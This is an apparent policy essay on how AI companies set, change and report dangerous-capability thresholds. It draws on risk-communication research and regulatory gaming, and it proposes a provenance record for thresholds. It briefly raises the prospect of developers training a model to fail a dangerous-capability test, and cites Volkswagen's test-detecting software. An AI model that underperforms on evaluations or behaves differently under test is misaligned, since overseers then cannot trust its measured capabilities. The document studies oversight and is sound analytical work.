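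In November 2026 Anthropic reached the opposite kind of verdict about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. Saying "not crossed" can be as careful as saying "cannot rule out" if the probability of a crossing is low enough, but for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, it has to be very low. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the company would need to be 99.9% sure that the model had not crossed the threshold.

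Tests can hardly provide that much confidence. Evaluators can't ethically let a weapons team try replacing its scarce experts with a model to see whether it works. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's verdict but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A safety margin gives warning only if someone tests a version of a model whose ability falls within it. If ability can jump from well below the threshold to well above it between two rounds of testing, a reassuring result for Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence about its successor.

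OpenAI did catch such a jump in August, when Astra was still in development and every earlier model had been rated High or lower. But a hacking test can produce a working attack on a real browser, which is hard to misread. In biology, evaluators have to infer the danger from a model's answers and its predictions about proteins, and the first clear sign that they set the threshold too high might be an event outside the laboratory.

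## How readers and regulated parties respond to a stated limit

A threshold matters because readers draw conclusions from it and companies change what they do to avoid crossing it. Some of the best evidence on readers comes from research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. People can test their own homes, compare the result with an official number and decide whether to pay for repairs, so researchers can see how they interpret the number.

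### The radon action level

EPA recommends that people fix any home with 4 picocuries of radon per litre of air (pCi/L) or more. According to EPA's *Why is radon the public health risk that it is?*, there is no known safe level, and people should consider repairs starting at 2 pCi/L. EPA also notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a national level of 2.7 pCi/L where possible, and never above 8.1. A home at 3 pCi/L is therefore below the level at which EPA recommends repairs but above the 2.7 that WHO prefers.

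The risk at a given reading also depends heavily on smoking. At 4 pCi/L, about 62 in 1,000 smokers would die of lung cancer, compared with about 7 in 1,000 people who have never smoked. At 1.3 pCi/L, the average for American homes, about 20 in 1,000 smokers would. A smoker in an average home, where the reading is well below the action level, has nearly three times the risk of a never-smoker whose home is at the action level.

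EPA complains that many Americans presume any radon level under 4 pCi/L is "safe", especially when they buy and sell houses. This is the agency's impression rather than a survey result, but experiments give it some support.

### What a line adds to a number

*Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) reports on a study of about 2,300 homes in New York State. In December 1986 the owners received their radon readings along with one of several explanations. Each of four experimental booklets gave the cancer risk either in numbers or only in words, and either gave firm instructions or left the judgement to the reader. Other owners received EPA's brochure or a one-page fact sheet.

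Different booklets did best on different measures. The booklet that used words and gave no firm instructions taught people the most about radon. The two that used numbers did the most to bring people's perceived risk into line with the estimated risk. Firm instructions and EPA's brochure made people less willing to pay for more information, which is good only if they already knew enough.

Smith, Desvousges and colleagues (1990), in *Can public information programs affect risk perceptions?*, concluded from radon research that people given risk categories without numbers can treat the boundaries as thresholds. Their responses then jump at a boundary even though the risk hardly changes there. With a boundary at 4 pCi/L, for example, a home at 4.1 has only about 5% more radon than one at 3.9. This supports printing the measured quantity next to the verdict, so that readers can see how close it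 is to the threshold.

To test a fuller explanation, Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998), in *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, later asked 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina to imagine that radiation had turned up in their homes. Everyone in the groups below received a radiation level and a cancer risk. Some also received a chart with a ladder of radiation levels, an arrow marking their own level, comparisons with other risks, and EPA's action level. The homeowners then answered four questions about how threatened they felt, with total scores ranging from 4 to 23.

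| Source of the radiation | Lifetime cancer risk | Threat, risk number only | Threat, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | 400 in 1,000 | 16.2 | Not tested |
| Radon | 40 in 1,000 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Illegally used nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Natural uranium in concrete | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 7.6 |

When people saw only the risk number, they felt almost as threatened by nuclear waste as by radon, although the radon was 4,000 times as dangerous. The chart helped people tell a large risk from a small one. It raised the perceived threat from radon by about 2 points, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in the actual risk did, and lowered the perceived threat from the two small risks by about 2 points.

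The action level was only one part of that chart, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the rest. Sandman and colleagues report that their earlier studies did find benefits from a recommended action level, from advice for each range of readings, and from the ladder itself. But people feel more threatened when their result appears higher on the ladder, and whoever draws the ladder affects that position by choosing where it ends. Moving a result from a quarter to three quarters of the way up had about the same effect as doubling the risk.

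Another group received no information about cancer risk, only a comparison with normal outdoor radiation. Hearing that their level was "20 times greater" than normal raised the perceived threat from radon to 16.4, slightly more than the chart did. Sandman and colleagues warn that such a comparison can mislead when the normal level is itself dangerous or when many times the normal level is still harmless. AI companies make a similar comparison when they report that a model adds little to what existing models can do. If readers respond as these homeowners did, the comparison will strongly reassure them, whatever the total risk.

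Whether a threshold improves communication depends partly on how readers are meant to respond. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) lists seven criteria, including whether people agree with the advice, whether people facing the same risk respond alike, and whether those facing a larger dose are more concerned. A single threshold may do well on the first two and badly on the third if everyone below it relaxes equally. More categories can help a little, though each one adds a boundary that somebody has to choose. *Communicating Radon Risk*, an Irish experiment with 1,700 adults, found that adding a "moderate" band to a map of high-risk and low-risk areas raised perceived risk in the areas the band covered.

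### When "below the standard" reassures people

The radon studies concern a natural gas and a decision people make for themselves. People react differently when a company or an agency tells them that pollution is below a limit. *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?* (Johnson and Chess, 2003) surveyed people living within a mile of industrial facilities in New Jersey and found that such a comparison reassured perhaps as many as half of them. According to *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), about half also doubted that the government would set limits properly, and thought that it considered economics as well as health.

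The residents also read about an industrial chemical in their drinking water. Depending on the version, the level before treatment was just above or just below the standard, and the level after treatment was just below the standard or half of it. People were very concerned in every version, with no significant differences between versions. If they had treated the standard as the boundary between safe and unsafe, they should have worried less about water that never exceeded it. But the treated water met the standard in every version, so the experiment didn't test how people react when the water they drink exceeds it.

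Johnson and Chess think trust explains the divided reactions better than knowledge does, though they are not certain. People who dislike industry or government, often the ones officials most want to reassure, tend to doubt the limit itself. Saying that a level is "below the standard" is therefore most reassuring to people already inclined to believe it.

The two sets of studies fit together fairly well. Readers who trust whoever set a limit can treat it as the border between safe and unsafe, while readers who don't may ignore it. Readers of AI risk reports can likewise mistake the threshold for a measurement or reject the measurement along with the threshold. An AI company's report resembles the factory's more than the radon test, since readers can't control the risk. Readers may distrust the AI company more than the factory because it has often written the limit itself, which a factory seldom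 does.

### Scientists who state their values

If a threshold is a choice, reporting it honestly means disclosing that somebody's values influenced it. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) describes two online experiments, with 494 and 482 American adults, that tested how such a disclosure affects trust. Participants read a slide from a talk by an invented scientist on bisphenol A, a chemical used in food-can linings. The scientist said he valued economic growth, said he valued public health, or mentioned no values. In one experiment he assessed whether the chemical causes harm, and in the other he recommended more or less regulation.

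The table gives the effects on a seven-point scale of trust. The first two rows compare the scientist with one who mentioned no values.

| What the scientist said | Assessing the science | Recommending a policy |
|---|---|---|
| That he valued economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| That he valued public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| That the chemical causes harm or needs more regulation, instead of the opposite | +1.33 | +1.46 |

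Stating a value never significantly increased trust, even among people who shared it. The largest drop in trust (−1.96) was among people who favoured public health, when the scientist favoured growth and also called for less regulation. An AI company could face a similar drop, because it has a commercial interest and usually reports that its model is safe enough to release. But readers probably already know about that interest, so admitting it may reduce trust less than it did for a scientist they had assumed was neutral.

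The penalty may not be real, though. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence that stating values reduces trust, or that trust depends on whether people share the scientist's values. They did again find that the scientist's conclusion affected how trustworthy he seemed, and in both original experiments his conclusion had a larger effect than the values he stated. The original results were exploratory, with between 67 and 171 people in each subgroup and samples that were younger and more liberal than the country's population. A cautious reading is that the average penalty is between zero and about one point on a seven-point scale.

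Neither study tested the kind of disclosure an AI report needs. "I value economic growth" describes a person's general outlook, whereas an AI report needs to give a checkable reason for a specific decision, such as "We set the threshold at 50% because our security team judged lower scores to be of little use to attackers."

### Stating the uncertainty

The evidence on numerical uncertainty is more consistent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw only a figure, on a subject such as immigration or global warming, while others also saw a range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and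 mostly when the warning was verbal.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. An AI company would therefore lose little trust by writing "6 of 10 runs, 95% interval 26% to 88%" instead of "60%", and a range is probably better than a phrase such as "results may vary".

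These results support disclosing the uncertainty in a measurement, but they don't necessarily apply to thresholds. Explaining a threshold shows readers that somebody chose it and could have chosen differently. This may raise suspicions that reporting an interval does not, since an interval shows only that the exact value is unknown.

### Firms just below a legal line

Regulated companies have stronger reasons than readers to care exactly where a line is. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones on those with at least $50 billion. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks just under these lines with other banks before and after the law. Those just under the lines slowed their growth and charged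 more for loans. They had an obvious motive to stay below, since a bank that grew slightly past $10 billion took on the full cost of the extra rules at once.

French employment law is an even clearer example. Many duties used to begin when a firm reached 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, show that far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. Later French research compared firms' reported headcounts with payroll records and found much less clustering below 50 in the payroll records. It appears that some firms stayed below the threshold and others underreported their headcount.

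When an AI law sets a threshold on training compute, such as 10^25 operations, a developer can stay below it by training a smaller model or by choosing the measurement conventions that give the lowest total. The European Commission's counting rules may leave a developer near the threshold room to do the second without lying.

A company can also make the test result misleading. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The limit and the laboratory measurement were both clear, but the measurement no longer represented emissions on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

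### AI developers near a threshold

Nobody has published comparable evidence that AI developers cluster below a compute threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find because researchers can compare thousands of banks or firms, but only a few dozen companies train models near 10^25 operations, and many don't disclose their compute. A gap just above the threshold could also come from the cost of chips. Claims that developers will keep a model's training compute just under the threshold, or train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test, are still predictions.

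Better evidence shows companies changing their rules when a model is close to triggering them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required the company's stronger security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. OpenAI likewise decided to revise its framework when Astra might already have reached the Critical threshold.

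Only the timing of each revision is documented, not the motive. A company learns most about whether a requirement is practical when it first has to meet it, so revising the requirement then can be sensible, but it can also be a way to avoid an expensive duty. Outsiders can't tell which without the company's reasons and a record of what it knew about the model when it made the change.

Companies don't always try to stay below a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra Critical although it could have argued for a lower rating. Crossing a capability threshold also advertises a powerful product, while a bank gets no such benefit from crossing $10 billion in assets. Companies may therefore have less incentive to cluster just below voluntary capability thresholds than below legal thresholds that only add costs.

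### Would admitting the choice weaken trust?

A company or agency might reasonably worry that saying it chose its threshold will hurt it. Critics could quote the statement against it, while a rival that presented its own threshold as science would seem more authoritative. Elliott and colleagues' results give this worry some support, and the New Jersey residents show that many people already suspect that limits serve economic interests.

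The main reply is that trust based on a misunderstanding fails when somebody exposes the choice. One experiment that Johnson summarises comes close to testing this. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit over asbestos in a school. Comparing the asbestos with unrelated everyday risks lowered their estimates of the danger and of the installer's guilt, but the estimates rose again when an expert for the other side criticised the comparison. They rose less, or not at all, when the installer's expert had already raised and answered the likely criticisms. All these effects were small compared with those of people's existing beliefs about risk.

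Other results support this. In another of Johnson's experiments, a factory manager who stated that the risk "should be acceptable to you" got no worse ratings for his comparisons and gained some trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that researchers who criticised their own earlier work seemed more trustworthy to the public. Van der Bles, quoted in Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warns of a backlash "if people end up feeling misled" by numbers that sounded too certain. Such a backlash is plausible, and the European banks that passed a stress test and then needed rescuing show how it could happen, but the uncertainty experiments did not measure it.

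The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Suppose that disclosure costs d points of trust for certain, while concealment costs D points if somebody exposes it, with probability q. Disclosure is better for trust when

q × D > d

Nobody has measured the penalty for exposure, so this example assumes it is 2 points. If d is 0.46, the smaller of the penalties that Elliott and colleagues found for assessing the science, disclosure is better when the chance of exposure is above 23%. If d is zero, as the replication suggests it may be, disclosure is better at any chance above zero. Exposure is not certain, though. Douglas Costle did not admit that EPA's ozone limit was a value judgement until a later interview, and a company might expect to keep its reasons private more successfully than EPA did.

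The reply is probably right for companies under as much scrutiny as the leading AI developers, but it doesn't prove that honesty always benefits a company. The stronger reason for disclosure is that people can make bad decisions when they mistake a chosen threshold for the point where danger begins. A smoker who believes that 3.9 pCi/L is safe may leave a dangerous house unrepaired, and an official who believes that danger starts at 50% may approve a model they would otherwise have questioned. If disclosure makes such people trust the verdict less, that can be an improvement. Critics will use the disclosed reasons against the company, but they will have to argue with those reasons instead of just alleging that the company made the number up.

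### The missing experiment on AI reports

All of this evidence comes from other fields. No published experiment seems to test how the public or officials read a system card, an AI safety rating or a company's threshold. The closest is *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, in which American adults read a scientist's account of why he or she was developing AI for medical diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent identified more with the story, and those who identified more with it were more inclined to accept its message. The account gave reasons for building a helpful tool, so the study doesn't show how readers would react to a company's reasons for tolerating a danger.

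A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same score of 40% and randomly vary whether the threshold is 35% or 50%, and whether the report explains who chose it and why. They would then ask readers whether the model is safe, whether scientists discovered the threshold, and how far they trust the company. Showing some readers a news story revealing that the company had picked the number itself would then measure the missing D. If answers on a seven-point trust scale typically vary by about 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 400 people in each group. Officials and legislators would be much harder to recruit in such numbers, but their reading of "below our threshold" matters more than the public's for decisions about release.

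## How to write down where a threshold came from

A company that admits it chose a threshold helps readers only if they can check the choice. To make that practical, it can publish a short provenance record when it adopts the threshold and attach the record to every verdict that relies on the threshold. The table shows twelve entries, each filled in badly and then well, for an invented company whose hacking test has 100 tasks.

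| Entry | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | "Significant cyber capability" | Completes at least 35% of the tasks in our hacking test |
| Measured quantity and unit | "Cyber score" | Tasks completed, in per cent, with an exact 95% interval |
| Conventions | "Standard settings" | One attempt per task, 100 million tokens, safeguards off |
| Baseline | "Existing tools" | People using the tools of 2023, who completed 15 tasks |
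| Who chose it and when | "Leadership" | The board, on 3 March 2026, advised by the head of security |
| Reason | "Reflects our commitment to safety" | Our security staff judged that models scoring 50% would give criminals real help |
| Rejected alternatives | (blank) | 50%, because it leaves no margin; 25%, because an older model reached it and we know of no resulting harm |
| Safety margin | "Conservative" | 15 points: 10 for weak prompting, 5 for improvements after release |
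| Standard of proof | "Based on all the evidence" | We treat a model as past the threshold if its interval reaches 35% |
| Consequence | "Appropriate safeguards" | Only vetted customers get access |
| Review date | "Periodically" | 1 September 2026, or after any real attack that used the model |
| Past changes | "Updated from time to time" | 50% until 3 March 2026; we had no results for an unreleased model on that date |

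The bad entries would be true of almost any threshold, so nobody could use them to dispute this one. The good entries let an outsider reproduce the verdict or object to a particular choice. The standard of proof, for example, lowers the point at which this company will restrict access from 35 completions to 26, because a model that completes 26 of the 100 tasks has an exact interval of 18% to 36%.

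If nobody remembers why the company chose 35%, the entry should be "no reason recorded", even though that is embarrassing. Readers who see a blank may assume that a good reason exists.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a hard test for the record, because it combines several conditions. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two ways. One is replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires both of the following:

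1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without much AI help and the fastest rate it saw without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" is easy to misread here. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which a developer trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together have the effect of 9 times as much computing. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. Gains compound, so this is

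9 × 9 = 81

Someone who took "double" to mean twice the yearly gain would look for a gain of 18 instead. At r times the normal pace, the yearly gain is 9^r, which reaches 18 when r is about 1.32. They would therefore declare the threshold crossed when progress had sped up by only about a third.

The second condition is there because a company could reach 81 without automating anything. If it trained with 27 times as much computing power and its algorithms improved 3-fold as usual, the total would be 27 × 3 = 81, but the extra computing power would explain the whole speed-up. If computing power grew 3-fold and algorithms improved 27-fold, automated research would be a plausible cause.

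The replacement test depends on prices as well as ability. Suppose a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all their work for $6 billion would not meet the test, but the same models would if the price fell to $4 billion.

| Entry | On record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | Replacement of all researchers, or doubled progress plausibly caused by automation | How a verdict about the company's pace applies to a single model |
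| Measured quantity and unit | "Aggregate capabilities" | An index or a unit |
| Conventions | Doubling means two years' progress in one | How much of the faster year Anthropic must already have observed |
| Baseline | The higher of the expected rate and the fastest three-generation rate, both without much AI help | Either rate as a number |
| Who chose it and when | The board approves changes; in force since 8 July 2026 | Who first proposed doubling |
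| Reason | Fast AI progress could bring on all the other threats quickly | Why double and not 1.5 or 3 times |
| Rejected alternatives | Doubled researcher productivity; AI help that only offsets a slowdown | Other multiples |
| Safety margin | None, though Anthropic writes that earlier thresholds may be sensible | A margin |
| Standard of proof | "Plausible", for the role of automation | How likely the doubling itself has to be |
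| Consequence | Stronger security, central logs of AI development, outside review of heavily redacted risk reports | A fixed rule on pausing when competitors are close |
| Review date | Risk reports every three to six months discuss whether Anthropic has crossed it | A date for reviewing the threshold itself |
| Past changes | A dated changelog | A marked-up comparison for the 2026 rewrite |

The changes to Anthropic's AI research threshold are unusually well documented. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. By February 2026, according to its policy page, ruling out the lower threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In that month's rewrite, Anthropic described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity,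 and in April the company specified that it meant progress.

The July revision gives a good example of how to record a rejected alternative. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI help brings it back to the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the pace is the same as before. Anthropic decided that this should not count toward the threshold, because a trend that two opposing forces hold level may well stay level. The company also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders can dispute the decision because they know what Anthropic considered and why it rejected it.

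### How companies measure the pace of progress

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simplified form, the index treats a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting this curve to many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a value of C, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. The pace of progress is then the rise in C per year. The size of a point is arbitrary, but it cancels out when one compares two paces. The comparison does assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom.

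The choice of benchmarks is another convention. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. An index for automated AI research might reasonably give more weight to software, which would put Fable first.

In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These analytic choices therefore add at least as much uncertainty as chance does.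 Anterola and colleagues' earlier estimate of about 2.7 rested on only two models.

METR judges, partly from interviews and internal data, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes this as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. That summary omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, so a reader could easily mistake the 2 for a measurement that happens to equal the threshold.

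METR's baseline also differs slightly from Anthropic's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio is too low if AI was already speeding up research towards the end of that period, because the baseline is then too fast. The ratio is too high if Anthropic had an earlier and faster run of three generations.

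METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is probably enough for a condition that requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

OpenAI's threshold for High self-improvement ability is based on how much a model helps each researcher, compared with 2024, not on the overall pace. In an assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met this threshold and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI also has its own version of Epoch's index, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. An index can reveal a change of pace that individual research tests miss, but a rise in it doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

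OpenAI supplies some entries of the record better than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it used to assess the High threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers know which results counted. For the earlier Astra model, OpenAI also described the conventions behind a 72-problem test of machine-learning skill. The model may check its score on a leaderboard up to three times per problem. The final score is a percentile rank against a set of strong reference solutions, so a score of 60 would mean beating 60% of those solutions, not solving 60% of the problems. The card also has a dated log of corrections, including one for health scores distorted by a misconfigured test.

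A fast-rising index doesn't mean models can replace researchers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI employees' jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. Epoch's work differs from Anthropic's, but the result is a good reason to report the two routes to the threshold separately.

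### The same verdict, blurred and separated

Suppose a company with Anthropic's threshold finds that its index rose 28 points in the past year. The index's fastest three-generation rate without much AI help was 16 points a year, and the company would have expected 14. The threshold requires the pace to be double both rates. The 28-point pace is exactly double the expected rate but only 1.75 times the fastest one, with a 95% interval of 1.25 to 2.25.

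The blurred verdict is a single sentence:

> AI has sped up our progress by a factor of 1.75, which is below our threshold of 2.

This sentence credits AI with the whole speed-up, hides an interval that extends past 2, and ignores both the replacement test and what the company expects next year. The separated verdict is longer:

> We measured a 28-point rise in our index in the year to 30 September, which is 1.75 times our fastest earlier rate (95% interval 1.25 to 2.25). From this we infer about a 16% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. We expect a similar pace next year. Automation is a plausible cause of the speed-up, because computing power and staff grew at their usual rates. Our models could not yet replace all our researchers at any price. Our board chose the threshold, a ratio of 2, in July, and has no evidence that danger begins at 2 rather than at 1.5 or 3. Our decision rule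 is to treat the threshold as crossed if the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is above 10%, because we judge a miss to be nine times as bad as a false alarm. We are therefore treating it as crossed and will add the planned safeguards.

The 16% comes from treating the uncertainty as a bell curve centred on 1.75. The interval is 1 wide, so the standard error is 1 ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.255. A ratio of 2 is then 0.98 standard errors above the estimate, and about 16% of the curve lies above it. A company that thought the two mistakes equally bad would require a 50% chance and could honestly report the opposite verdict, "not crossed", from the same data.

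Anthropic's actual verdict depended on the words "observes or expects". In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first verdict is about a model and the second is about the company's direction.

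The difference could still affect what Anthropic has to do. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold, so on a literal reading an expectation about future models doesn't trigger this duty yet. Its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead would already apply, because that promise also covers a model the company "will imminently develop". An entry for consequences should specify which kind of verdict triggers each one.

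### What existing formats cover

Companies can base the measurement half of the record on STREAM, an August 2025 standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts and began with chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a company describes what a test measures and which threat it bears on, how evaluators built and scored it, how they got the model to show its ability, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the results informed the conclusion. A company that filled in the standard's three-page template would have good entries for the measured quantity and the conventions, but STREAM is about tests and largely doesn't cover where the company's threshold came from.

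Anthropic's requirements for its own risk reports cover more of the decision. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to assess, give the evidence about each model, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the risk that remains. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and review changes since the last report. The requirements don't call for a reason for where a threshold lies, a list of rejected alternatives or a standard of proof. A report could therefore meet every requirement without explaining why a ratio of 1.9 was or wasn't enough.

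The formats fit together fairly well. A company could use STREAM for each test, Anthropic's list for the overall assessment, and the provenance record for the threshold that connects them.

### How a record goes wrong

The easiest failure to detect is a company changing a threshold when it already has results for the model in question, because the dates show it. Anthropic's July revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the 15 July date of the models its August risk report assessed. The revision ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, but METR's figures suggest that overall progress did speed up, so this exclusion probably didn't decide the verdict. An entry listing what Anthropic had measured by 8 July would show whether it already had results when it changed the threshold. Marked-up versions of the policy also help. Anthropic's policy page links to them for versions 3.1 to 3.3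 but not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, where readers most needed one.

A proxy can also replace the threshold without acknowledgment. This has probably happened when a conclusion depends on a score or survey that isn't part of the threshold, and no argument connects the two. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

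A reason that someone wrote after the company chose the threshold is harder to detect. It may first appear in a document dated after the verdict, rely on evidence that did not exist when the company made the choice, or support other thresholds equally well. A late reason can still be a good one, as with the one-in-a-million cancer risk, but the record should show when it was actually written.

Redacting the deciding evidence is the most serious failure, because readers may not realise what they are missing. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this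 factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence was defensible if Anthropic's standard of proof was "more likely than not", but readers could not know the standard, the estimate or how uncertain the estimate was. Later, four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings as showing that it already had.

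Marking redactions, as Anthropic's policy requires, doesn't fully solve this problem, because the marks don't reveal evidence that was never in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, yet the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. The record should therefore name each piece of evidence that could have changed the verdict, including any the company is keeping secret.

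### Cost, security and false precision

Keeping these records takes far less work than measuring, though some companies will object that it is too much paperwork. Anthropic has four thresholds, so a complete set would have 48 entries, and most would change only when the policy did. By comparison, METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The entries that take the most work will be those for which nobody wrote down a reason. For new thresholds, a company can avoid that work by recording the reason when it sets them. A small developer could reasonably start with the one or two thresholds that affect whether it can release its model.

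Security is a better objection. Publishing the exact tasks could help a developer game the test, and publishing details of an attack could help criminals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate for research methods, and speeding up competitors could itself be dangerous, but it hardly applies to the date of a decision, the name of the body that made it or the standard of proof.

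For entries that must stay secret, METR's approach is worth copying. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. A company can also prove when it wrote a secret entry by publishing the entry's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor who later reads the entry can check that it matches the hash. This would expose a reason written after the hash was published, but not one that was false from the start.

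The last objection is that a record full of numbers will make guesses look like science. The 16% in the separated verdict has this problem because it covers only the uncertainty in the interval, and METR's results for Anthropic varied much more with the method of analysis. A company can deal with this by giving a range, such as "between 5% and 40%, depending on the method", or by stating its standard of proof in words. For example, it could write, "We will treat the threshold as crossed if any analysis we consider reasonable gives a ratio of 2." Anyone can apply that rule, although it contains no probability. Under it, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.
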